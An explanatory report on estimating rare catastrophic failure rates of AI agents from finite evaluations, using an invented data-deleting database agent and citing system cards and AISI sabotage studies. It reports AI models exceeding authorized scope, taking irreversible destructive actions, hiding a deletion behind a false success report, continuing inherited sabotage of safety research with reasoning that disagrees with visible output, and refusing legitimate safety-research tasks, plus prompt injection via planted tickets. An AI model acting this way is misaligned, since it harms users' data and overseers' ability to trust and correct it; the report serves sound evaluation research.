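# Rare catastrophic failures in AI evaluations: what a low per-run rate implies when a system is used many times

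## What is a per-run failure rate?

A per-run failure rate is the probability that an AI system does a specified harmful thing during one task. Developers estimate it before release by giving the system many tasks and counting how often the harm occurs. Very small counts are difficult to deal with because people may use the system far more often than anyone could test it.

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which a company has built an agent to maintain customer databases. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands to other software. The company tests the agent on 10,000 tasks, and in one of them it irreversibly deletes customer data. After release, the agent will carry out 1 million tasks a day, so it will complete another 10,000 in under fifteen minutes. Developers do test for this kind of harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6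 Astra*, which covers a model released in September 2026, lists data loss among the destructive actions OpenAI tested for in realistic computer environments.

A *run* is one complete attempt by the system at one task, from first instruction to final output or action. A *failure* is a run in which the system does the specified harmful thing, as judged by a stated scoring rule, so a run in which the agent wipes three tables counts as one failure. The number of test runs is *n* and the number of failures in those runs is *k*, so here n = 10,000 and k = 1. The per-run failure rate, *p*, is the probability that a run drawn from a stated set of situations ends in a failure. *Exposure*, *N*, is the number of runs in real use over a stated period, here 1 million a day. An *incident* is a failure in real use. If p in use were exactly 1 in 10,000, the company should expect Np = 100 incidents a day.

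### The observed fraction and the unknown rate

The fraction k/n describes the 10,000 runs that were tested, while p is the failure rate across all the runs the company might have drawn, which nobody observes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The share of attacks that succeeded is an estimate, and the conclusions people draw from it concern the underlying quantity. If one test run in 10,000 deleted data, the claim that the agent deletes data about once in 10,000 runs is an inference, and it can be wrong even if every run was scored perfectly.

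The number of deletions in a test can vary considerably by chance. Suppose p really is 1 in 10,000 and the company repeats the whole test many times on fresh tasks. With the same agent, about 37% of the repeats will show no deletion, another 37% will show one, and 26% will show two or more. A single deletion is also consistent with a wide range of rates. An agent with a true rate of 3 in 10,000 produces exactly one deletion in roughly 15% of such tests, and so does an agent with a true rate of 1 in 50,000.

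An *upper confidence bound* is a value computed from the test results so that, over repeated tests, it lies above the true rate with a stated frequency, usually 95%. For one failure in 10,000 independent runs, the bound is about 4.7 in 10,000 (the next section gives the formula). If the true rate were 4.7 in 10,000, a test of this size would show one failure or none only about 5% of the time, and a higher true rate would make that result even less likely.

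The 95% describes the method. If a company computed such a bound after every test, the true rate would be below the bound at least 95% of the time in the long run. Saying that this agent's rate has a 95% chance of being below 4.7 in 10,000 would also require some view of which rates were plausible before the test. The true rate may not be close to 4.7 in 10,000. The bound also accounts only for chance variation in the test results, so it does not change if the scoring script overlooks some deletions or the test tasks differ from the real ones.

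### What the rate depends on

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failure rate depends on the model and on the procedure used to elicit the failure, the scoring rule, the threat considered and how testers sample the runs. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same, so it is a mistake to speak of the rate as a property of the model alone, like its size, as people often do. The deletion example shows how much the rate can change, using invented counts and the same model each time.

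A per-run failure rate depends partly on elicitation, meaning how the test tries to bring out the failure. The company wrote its 10,000 tasks the way ordinary customers would. A tester now rewrites them so that the agent cannot finish as asked, for example because the disk is full, and adds instructions that stress a deadline. Deletions rise from 1 to 40 in 10,000. OpenAI uses a test of this type, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Because of how the test was built, the 48% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday work. The 0% is also an observed fraction, so the upper bound on the underlying rate is above zero however many runs were done.

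The skill of the investigator eliciting the behaviour also matters. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic had an investigator model probe Mythos Preview in about 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. Mythos Preview was itself a far better investigator than older models and drew out concerning behaviour more effectively. The choice of investigator changed the precise findings, but the overall trends between models remained.

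A failure rate measured "without production safeguards" can also mislead, because in use the model runs with other software around it. If the company requires a person to approve every bulk deletion, the model may attempt deletions as often as before while the rate of lost data falls. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for instance against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), and reported that its safeguards closed the gap in practice.

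The failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that besides the one permanent loss, six runs deleted data that the company could restore from a backup, and thirty more issued a delete command that failed for lack of permission. The same 10,000 transcripts then yield 1, 7 or 37 failures, depending on whether the rule counts permanent losses, all losses or all attempts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 90 prompts from several models. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Google's small Gemma model failed 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 1.3%. When failures to refuse and gibberish also counted, the rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. The gap between the models changed too. Gemma's failure rate was 4 times as high as GPT-OSS's under the first rule, 11 times as high under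 a middle rule that left out gibberish, and 2.5 times as high under the broadest.

A rule that inspects only the end of a run can miss failures that happened earlier. An agent could delete the customer table, create an empty one with the same name and report that nothing went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which used language models to label the mistakes in failed runs, found that the final step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs.

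The failure rate also depends on which threat the company tests. So far only honest customers have used the agent. If the company instead tests what happens when an outsider plants an instruction to purge records in a support ticket, it might find 50 deletions in 10,000 runs, or 1 in 200. An outsider can also submit more than one ticket. With 200 independent tries at that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Both figures are correct, but the first is for a single attempt and the second is for 200. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the choice between one attempt and the best of many as part of defining a success rate.

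Sampling is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose the agent deletes data only in jobs that give it write access to a live database. If it does so in 1 of 100 such jobs, and they make up 1% of the work, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. A test set in which half the jobs give this access will show about 50 failures in 10,000 jobs, while one without any such jobs will show none, however long the test runs. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one mix of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate under another mix unless some assumption links the two.

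The choice of test scenarios can also favour one model over another. Some of Anthropic's audit scenarios continued real sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had acted recklessly. The system card acknowledges that a new model that behaved equally badly in different situations would look better than it should. Settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, also affect the failure rate, sometimes in an unexpected direction. When Broadwater raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8, the failure rate of GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to about 3%.

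### Per sample, per input and per step

Reported rates also use different units, which are often unstated. A language model picks its output partly at random, so the same input can lead to a safe run one time and a failure the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the term *elicitation probability* for the chance that a run on one fixed input produces the failure. If the company reruns its one failed task 1,000 times and sees 200 deletions, that task has an elicitation probability of about 20%. This is not an estimate of p, because the company chose the task for having failed.

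The two quantities are connected. Draw a task at random, run it once, and the chance of failure is the average elicitation probability over all tasks:

p = E[elicitation probability of a random task]

Very different agents can share that average. One agent might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deletion on every task, while another causes a deletion every time on one task in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both have p = 1 in 10,000. Engineers can reproduce and repair the second agent's fault at once, but 1,000 reruns of a task that the first agent failed would most likely produce no deletions. Jones and colleagues define the behaviour frequency as the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is zero for the first agent and 1 in 10,000 for the second.

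Kaur found that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 did not clearly separate the failure rate per prompt from the rate per response. The card reported a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. The testers had drawn five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad responses. If each of the 4 prompts had between one and five, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. That rate was the one that mattered for release, because users receive individual responses.

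Long tasks add a third unit, the step: one command or one tool call. If a run has T steps and each independently causes the failure with probability q, then

p = 1 − (1 − q)^T

With 50 steps per run, the agent's rate of 1 in 10,000 runs corresponds to about 1 in 500,000 steps. A rate of 1 in 10,000 steps would mean a deletion in about one run in 200, so someone who misread it as 1 in 10,000 runs would underestimate the per-run rate by a factor of fifty. The difference between per-step and per-run rates is more striking when errors are common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent with 99% reliability at each step has a less than even chance of getting 69 steps in a row right.

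They offer this only as a baseline. The general form replaces q with a hazard λₜ, the probability that the failure first occurs at step t given that it has not occurred before:

p = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

The hazard at each step can depend on earlier steps. In a small illustrative model from Wang and colleagues, an agent has a 3% chance per step of slipping into a mistaken state and, once there, a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. Over 100 steps, it avoids irreversible failure about 10% of the time if it never recovers from a mistake, and about 60% of the time if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. In the database example, the mistaken state might be a belief that the live table is a test copy. Such recovery seems to be uncommon without outside help. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that agents caught a mistake on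 their own, with nothing visibly broken, in only about one run in seven.

Measured success can also be higher than the independence formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software requests, GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time, which predicts about 35% success over 20 segments. It achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap came from grading, since the chains did not have to pass every intermediate check again. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, calls independent compounding a useful null model and not a confirmed law, which seems right. When whole runs are available and a failure can happen only once per run, it is safer to multiply failures per step by average steps per run, which gives failures per run exactly without assuming independence. The independence formula is needed only to predict a long run from steps tested in isolation.

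Some failures arise from several steps together. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Most of these steps could easily have passed if scored separately, because the harm lay in how they connected.

### Rare failures and irreversible harm

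For most errors, a low rate is good enough. Suppose the agent also writes dates in the wrong format in 1 run out of 100. That makes 10,000 errors a day, which a nightly script can find and fix. The cost of these errors is proportional to their number, so the company can budget for it.

A permanent deletion cannot be fixed afterwards. Wang and colleagues observe that a test database can be reset but a sent message cannot be recalled. The same command may therefore be harmless in testing and irreversible in use, so the scoring rule has to be based on what the command would have done to live data. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic takes this approach and counts an action as reckless if it goes beyond the user's request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse.

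When even one event would be unacceptable, the chance that it happens at all is what matters, and the average harm per run is no longer a useful guide. Say the company could tolerate losing all of a customer's records once in ten years. At 1 million runs a day, that is one failure in about 3.65 billion runs. An agent that reliable would almost certainly pass a test of 10,000 runs without a failure, but an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs would also pass about 90% of the time, and it would cause about ten such losses every day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the same problem for deliberate misuse, where a technique for getting round a model's safeguards may fail in thousands of test attempts and still work within a million attempts after deployment.

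Better reliability can lead to more failures, because people respond to it by handing over more work. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic's staff found the model unusually reliable and so used it more broadly, often with more powers and less human interaction. It describes the rare failures that remained as quite concerning. Anthropic judged that the model took reckless actions at a lower rate than its predecessors, but incidents still increased. The company attributed the increase mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to worse behaviour in earlier versions of the model. If an improvement halves the per-run failure rate p and the resulting trust triples the number of runs N, the expected number of incidents rises by half.

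## What do zero or a few failures in many runs show?

Suppose the database agent had finished all 10,000 test runs without deleting anything. If each run fails with probability p, and no run affects another, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on average once in 50,000 runs would pass this 10,000-run test 82% of the time. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would pass only about one such test in 22,000. A clean test is therefore very strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 50,000.

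### The rule of three

After a clean test, the 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening. It solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this shortcut, 3/n for n clean runs, the *rule of three*. Kaur credits it to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who set it out in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the rule is slightly too high for small tests. After 20 clean runs the exact bound is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%, but by 100 runs the two differ by 0.05 percentage points.

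The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the choice of 95% confidence. The bound is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%, so raising confidence in the same limit from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many clean runs. But lowering the limit by a factor of ten at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

The derivation requires no theory of how the agent works, but it assumes that the company drew its test runs independently and at random from the situations the claim covers. Runs that share a template or a flaw carry less information, so the real bound is looser. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that without random sampling, a fixed model's errors can all lie in a small set of untested tasks. For tasks with a definite rule, such as arithmetic, they prove that reliably telling a perfect model from one with a few errors takes a number of queries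 on the order of the number of possible inputs divided by the number of errors, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. A random sample can put an upper bound on the share of tasks on which the agent deletes data, but it cannot support a claim that the agent never does so.

### One, two or three failures

The same reasoning works when the test does contain failures. The upper bound is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have had a 5% chance:

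Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published the method in 1934. Because the number of failures must be a whole number, the method cannot give exactly 95% confidence at every failure rate, and it errs towards a bound that is too high.

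For large n and small p, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count λ = np. The equation becomes

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^k/k!) = 0.05

One can solve it once for each k and then divide by whatever number of runs the test had.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Bound after 10,000 runs | Bound as a multiple of the observed fraction |
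|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 in 10,000 | none (fraction is zero) |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 in 10,000 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 in 10,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 in 10,000 | 2.6 |

With ten failures, the multiple falls to 1.7. The precision of an estimated rate depends mostly on how many failures the testers saw, so one failure in a million runs leaves as much relative uncertainty as one failure in 10,000.

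The table also shows that the first deletion raises the bound by a little over half, from 3.0 to 4.7 in 10,000. A company that saw one deletion and a company that saw none can draw fairly similar conclusions about their agents' deletion rates, although the first also has a transcript to study.

An upper bound doesn't show how low the rate might be. A two-sided 95% interval gives both a lower and an upper limit, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Suppose a test finds one failure in 10,000 runs, and let λ be the expected number of failures in that many runs. At the lower limit, the chance of one or more failures is 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and λ is about 0.025. At the upper limit, the chance of one failure or none is 2.5%, so λ is about 5.6. Dividing by 10,000 gives an interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, a range of about 220-fold. Comparing published bounds requires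 knowing which kind they are, because after n runs with no failures the two-sided upper limit is 3.7/n, while the one-sided limit is 3.0/n.

### How much does the prior decide?

To say how probable it is that this agent's rate lies below some value, the company needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the rates it considered plausible before the test. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the count to give a *posterior* distribution. The calculation is simple if the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, because the posterior is then

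Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

In effect, a is the number of failures seen before the test and b is the number of clean runs. The uniform prior has a = b = 1 and treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½ and puts more weight near 0 and near 1. Statisticians like it because it leads to the same conclusions whether they express the rate as a probability, as odds or on some other scale.

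Neither prior is a very natural description of what a developer believes about a rare failure. Someone who is unsure whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million might give every order of magnitude the same weight. That prior needs a lowest possible rate, because otherwise a test with no failures would leave all the probability concentrated at zero. The table gives each posterior's 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 runs.

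| Prior | 0 failures | 1 failure | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 in 10,000 | 4.7 in 10,000 | 17.0 in 10,000 |
| Jeffreys | 1.9 in 10,000 | 3.9 in 10,000 | 16.3 in 10,000 |
| Equal weight per order of magnitude, from 1 in a billion upwards | 0.5 in 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 15.7 in 10,000 |

The choice of prior hardly matters after ten failures, but it changes the answer by a factor of six when there are none. Even within the last prior, raising the lowest possible rate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million doubles the figure for a test with no failures, to about 1.05 in 10,000. The point estimate is just as sensitive. With no failures, the posterior mean is 1 in 10,000 under the uniform prior and half that under the Jeffreys prior.

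A prior based on experience can outweigh the test. Suppose the company treats its experience with earlier agents as equivalent to 100,000 clean runs, and so uses a = 1 and b = 100,000. Before the test, it is 95% sure that the rate is below 0.30 in 10,000. After 10,000 clean runs that bound falls to 0.27, and if one of those runs had deleted data it would be 0.43. The conclusion then depends on whether the earlier agents resemble the new one, which the test did not examine. This reasoning is legitimate if the evidence about earlier agents is good, but a company that reports only the 0.27 leaves out the prior, which accounts for nearly all of the result. One practical advantage of the uniform prior is that its answers almost match the Clopper-Pearson bounds.

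### Is a clean test stronger evidence than one failure?

Developers often want to know whether a new version is better than an old one, and an upper bound does not answer this directly. Kaur sets up the comparison with two hypotheses. In one, the failure rate has an elevated value p_u. In the other it has an acceptable value r·p_u, usually with r = 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. For a clean result it is

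Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)]^n ≈ e^(−n·p_u·(1 − r))

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favours the acceptable rate. For 520 prompts without a failure, with an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the elevated rate a 44% chance. If the database company started with the same belief about rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, then after 10,000 clean runs the ratio would be 0.61 and the elevated rate would have a 38% chance.

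Turning the formula round gives the number of clean runs needed to bring the likelihood ratio down to a chosen value τ:

n ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p_u·(1 − r))

At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, it takes 138 clean runs to halve the odds and 458 to cut them tenfold. At 1 in 10,000, it takes about 13,900 and 46,000. If no benchmark can feasibly exceed 100,000 independent trials, as Kaur supposes, a clean result can halve the odds only when the elevated rate is at least about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

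The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about cost and may well be too low for short, cheap runs. The result depends modestly on r, since even setting the acceptable hypothesis to a rate of zero would only halve the number of runs needed.

One observed failure has a likelihood ratio of its own:

Λ₁ = (1/r) · [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)]^(n−1)

The first factor favours the elevated rate, because a failure is more likely under it. The second favours the acceptable rate, because the other n − 1 runs were clean. Measuring evidence by the size of the logarithm of the ratio, Kaur finds that a clean result and a single failure are equally informative when

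p_u ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n·(1 − r))

which for 520 trials and r = 0.5 is about 0.00133, or 1 in 750. With rarer harms the single failure is the stronger evidence, by a factor of about 26 at 1 in 10,000. With more common harms the clean result is stronger, by a factor of 1.4 at 1 in 100, since testers would have expected to see several failures and their absence is surprising. At twice the crossing rate a single failure is no evidence at all, and beyond that it favours the safer hypothesis. If an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs ought to have produced ten deletions, seeing only one is good news.

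When 10,000 runs are used to compare a failure rate with half that rate, seeing no failures and seeing one failure are equally strong evidence if the higher rate is about 7 in 100,000. Above that, seeing no failures is stronger evidence. The database company compared 1 in 10,000 (10 in 100,000) with 1 in 20,000, so it would have learned more from a test with no deletions than it did from its single deletion. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the deletion raises the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 55%.

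I would not put much weight on the exact crossing rate, because it is far more sensitive to r than the required number of runs is.

If the acceptable rate were a hundredth of the elevated rate instead of half, the crossing for 520 trials would move from 1 in 750 to about 1 in 220. A reproduced failure also settles whether the model is capable of the harmful act, which no clean test can do.

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. A suite needs 299 prompts for a model that fails once in 100 times to have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures, and seven of the eight have at least that many. For a model that fails once in 1,000 times, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts, and none of the eight has that many. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, that model would show no failures 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes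 more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability takes about 3,700 prompts per model, and a comparison using AdvBench would detect it 23% of the time.

Kaur took only the size of each suite, assumed the harm rates, and treated the trials as approximately independent. Not all of the suites measure harm (XSTest measures how often models refuse safe requests). The audit is therefore a calculation about designs of a given size and does not show how often any actual model fails.

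Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign triggers the failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its result would provide no evidence. To know which case applies, testers have to try the campaign on a model known to have the problem, and Kaur found that developers almost never report how often that works. A hundred probes that each build on the last count as one trial.

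### Claiming that a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when a test justifies the claim that the true rate is below a threshold chosen by a regulator or developer. They treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the rate is at or above the threshold, and rejects that assumption only if so few failures would then be very unlikely. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 95% upper bound is below the threshold. The database company, with one failure in 10,000 runs, can claim a rate below 5 in 10,000 but not one below 4 in 10,000.

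A test's *power* is the chance that an agent that is good enough will pass. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with no failures allowed, the company needs about 30,000 runs. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would pass that test only 74% of the time. A test of 47,500 runs that allows one failure gives the same protection against a bad agent, and the good agent passes it 92% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and report that several widely cited findings of "no capability" came from tests too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

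They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. If a company examines twenty kinds of harm, and every true rate sits exactly at its threshold, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 64% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by twenty. The bound after a test with no failures then becomes 6.0/n instead of 3.0/n, so each harm needs twice as many runs for the same bound. They also derive a version of the Simes correction, which is less strict.

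### Stopping when the count looks good

All these bounds assume that the company did not use the results to decide how many runs to do. Suppose instead that it keeps testing until it can claim a rate below 3 in 10,000. It checks after 10,000 runs and stops if there are no failures. Otherwise it checks again at 16,000 runs and stops if there has been only one, then at 21,000 with two and at 26,000 with three. At each of these points the ordinary 95% bound is just below 3 in 10,000, so each check on its own would wrongly clear an agent whose true rate is 3 in 10,000 about 5% of the time. The probability that at least one of the four checks clears this agent is 10.6%, and further checks would increase it.

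A cruder version is to restart the count after each deleted failure and report the first 10,000 clean runs in a row. Any agent with a failure rate below 100% will eventually produce such a series. At a true rate of 3 in 10,000, this takes about 64,000 runs on average, and a reader who sees only the last 10,000 can't tell that there were earlier runs.

Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly because their stopping limits are set to control the error rates of the whole procedure. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one for industrial quality control in the 1940s. The evaluator chooses an elevated failure rate and an acceptable one, updates the likelihood ratio between them after every run, and stops when the ratio passes a lower or an upper limit. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the limits are 1/19 and 19.

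With an elevated rate of 3 in 10,000 and an acceptable rate of 3 in 100,000, the company could clear its agent after about 10,900 runs without a failure. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten, which takes about 8,500 more clean runs to offset. The agent would fail the test if two failures occurred within the first 6,150 runs. The company may check the result after every run, because the test's limits already account for repeated checks.

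Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The saving is presumably relative to larger fixed-size tests that allow a failure or two, because no test with a 5% error rate can clear a system in fewer than about 3 divided by the threshold rate runs. A system that fails at the threshold rate would complete any smaller number of runs without a failure more than 5% of the time.

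*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) offers a Bayesian answer. It relies on the stopping rule principle, which says that the posterior depends on the prior and the data, not on why testing stopped. This is correct if the prior is fixed in advance, but it does not restore the 95% guarantee. An agent that fails in 3 of every 10,000 runs still gets through the company's four checks 10.6% of the time, even if the company reports a Bayesian interval.

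Pilditch works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces the institute's software tool optstop, which stops testing an item, or a whole group of items, when the credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. The stated aim is to move computing effort to where uncertainty remains. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 items and ten repetitions, optstop would have cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, with scores close to those of the full test.

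Those settings all had success rates of roughly 5% or higher. As a safeguard for rarer events, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate falls below 1%. With this safeguard and the default settings, testing can stop once the interval is less than 1 percentage point wide. Under a simple model with a uniform prior, about 350 runs without a failure would make the interval that narrow. But 1 percentage point is 100 in 10,000, which is far too coarse for the database agent.

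Optstop's model for pass-or-fail scores does not allow any item a rate below about 0.25%, which is 25 times the rate in the example. The safeguard also applies only at the low end of the scale, so it would protect a company that scores each deletion as 1, but not one that scores each successful run as 1 and sees a 99.99% success rate. Pilditch acknowledges that a narrow interval is not necessarily a correct one. In simulations of the pass-or-fail model, intervals with a nominal 94% level contained the true value about 80% of the time. The tool seems well suited to measuring ordinary performance cheaply, but poorly suited to showing that a catastrophic failure is rare.

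### A zero count without a number of runs

AISI also reported no confirmed sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. The tasks included generating training data and choosing monitors for another model, and each gave the model ways to do the work badly on purpose. A second model played the users and produced the results of the assistant's commands. A grading model flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage, but the researchers reviewed flagged cases by hand and judged them to be false alarms.

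The rule of three would turn this result into an upper bound on the failure rate, but the text of the study does not give the total number of runs. Neither does AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the same work. The bound would be 1% with 300 runs per model and 0.1% with 3,000. Such counts are often missing. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm measure with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

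Even with the raw total, readers would have to decide what counts as a run. The model playing the user could return to an earlier point and try another approach, so one scenario might contain several branches. The researchers therefore calculated their rates in three ways. Refusals also complicate the count, because Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with the safety research, and a model that declines a task has little opportunity to sabotage it secretly. If half of the runs ended in refusal, the bound on sabotage among accepted tasks would be twice the bound for all runs.

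AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Across 297 scenarios, again no model began sabotage on its own. The post does not state how many times each model ran each scenario. If it was once, and if the scenarios were a random sample of a wider set of research tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unprompted sabotage would be 1.0% for each model. Ten runs of every scenario would lower the nominal bound to 0.1%, but repeated runs of one scenario are not new samples from that wider set. The two most recent models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused, so refusals removed few of their opportunities to sabotage.

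The later round added a test in which the model took over a job where earlier reasoning and actions had begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI is unsure what causes this.

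The post gives these rates without the number of cases, and that number affects how much weight the differences deserve. With 100 cases per model, the two-sided 95% interval would be 2.9% to 13.9% for Mythos Preview and 0.6% to 8.5% for Opus 4.6, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases per model, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The 7% applies only to jobs in which sabotage is already under way, so it is consistent with the zero for unprompted sabotage. AISI notes that a model could encounter such jobs in practice if it inherits work from another model. If 1 job in 1,000 reached Mythos Preview in that state, the model would continue the sabotage in about 7 of every 100,000 jobs, and a test of 297 ordinary jobs would include no such case 98% of the time.

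## How do dependent runs and grading errors change the bound?

The rule of three assumes every run is an independent draw and the grader (the script, model or person applying the scoring rule) catches every failure. Suppose instead that the database company wrote only 100 tasks, ran each one 100 times and saw no deletion. Its 10,000 clean runs no longer justify the bound of 3 in 10,000. If 1 job in 50 contains a trap that always makes the agent delete data, the true failure rate is 2%. A set of 100 jobs has a 13% chance of including no trap, in which case all 10,000 runs will be clean.

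### The design effect

Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several people in each household, because members of a household tend to give similar answers. They measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same task. When ρ is 0, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, and when ρ is 1, all runs on a task end the same way. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would provide as much information.

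With m = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 326 independent runs. If none of the runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/326, or about 0.9%, instead of 0.03%. With ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 100, the number of tasks, and the bound is about 3%.

For rare failures, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a task that failed once would fail again if the company reran it. Of the two agents compared earlier, the one with the same small chance of deletion on every task has ρ = 0, and the one that always fails on one task in 10,000 has ρ = 1. The company reran its one failed task 1,000 times and got 200 deletions, which suggests a ρ of about 0.2, though one task is weak evidence.

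After a clean test, there is no failed task to rerun, and the results are the same whether ρ is 0 or 1, so the company cannot use them to estimate ρ. It must assume a value or borrow one, perhaps from an earlier version of the agent or from a milder, more common failure, such as deletions it could restore from a backup. A borrowed value could easily be wrong because a common failure may depend on chance while a rare one depends on some feature of the task. The cautious choice is ρ = 1, which means counting tasks and ignoring repeat runs.

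The design effect describes the variance of an estimate, so using it for a zero count is an approximation, though a cautious one. The 0.9% bound matches a case in which a few tasks each fail 30% of the time and the rest never fail. If the chance of failure varied more smoothly between tasks, following a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound would be about 0.3%.

Tasks can also depend on each other. If the company generated its tasks from 20 templates, a flaw tied to one template would affect every task made from it, so m should be the total number of runs from a template.

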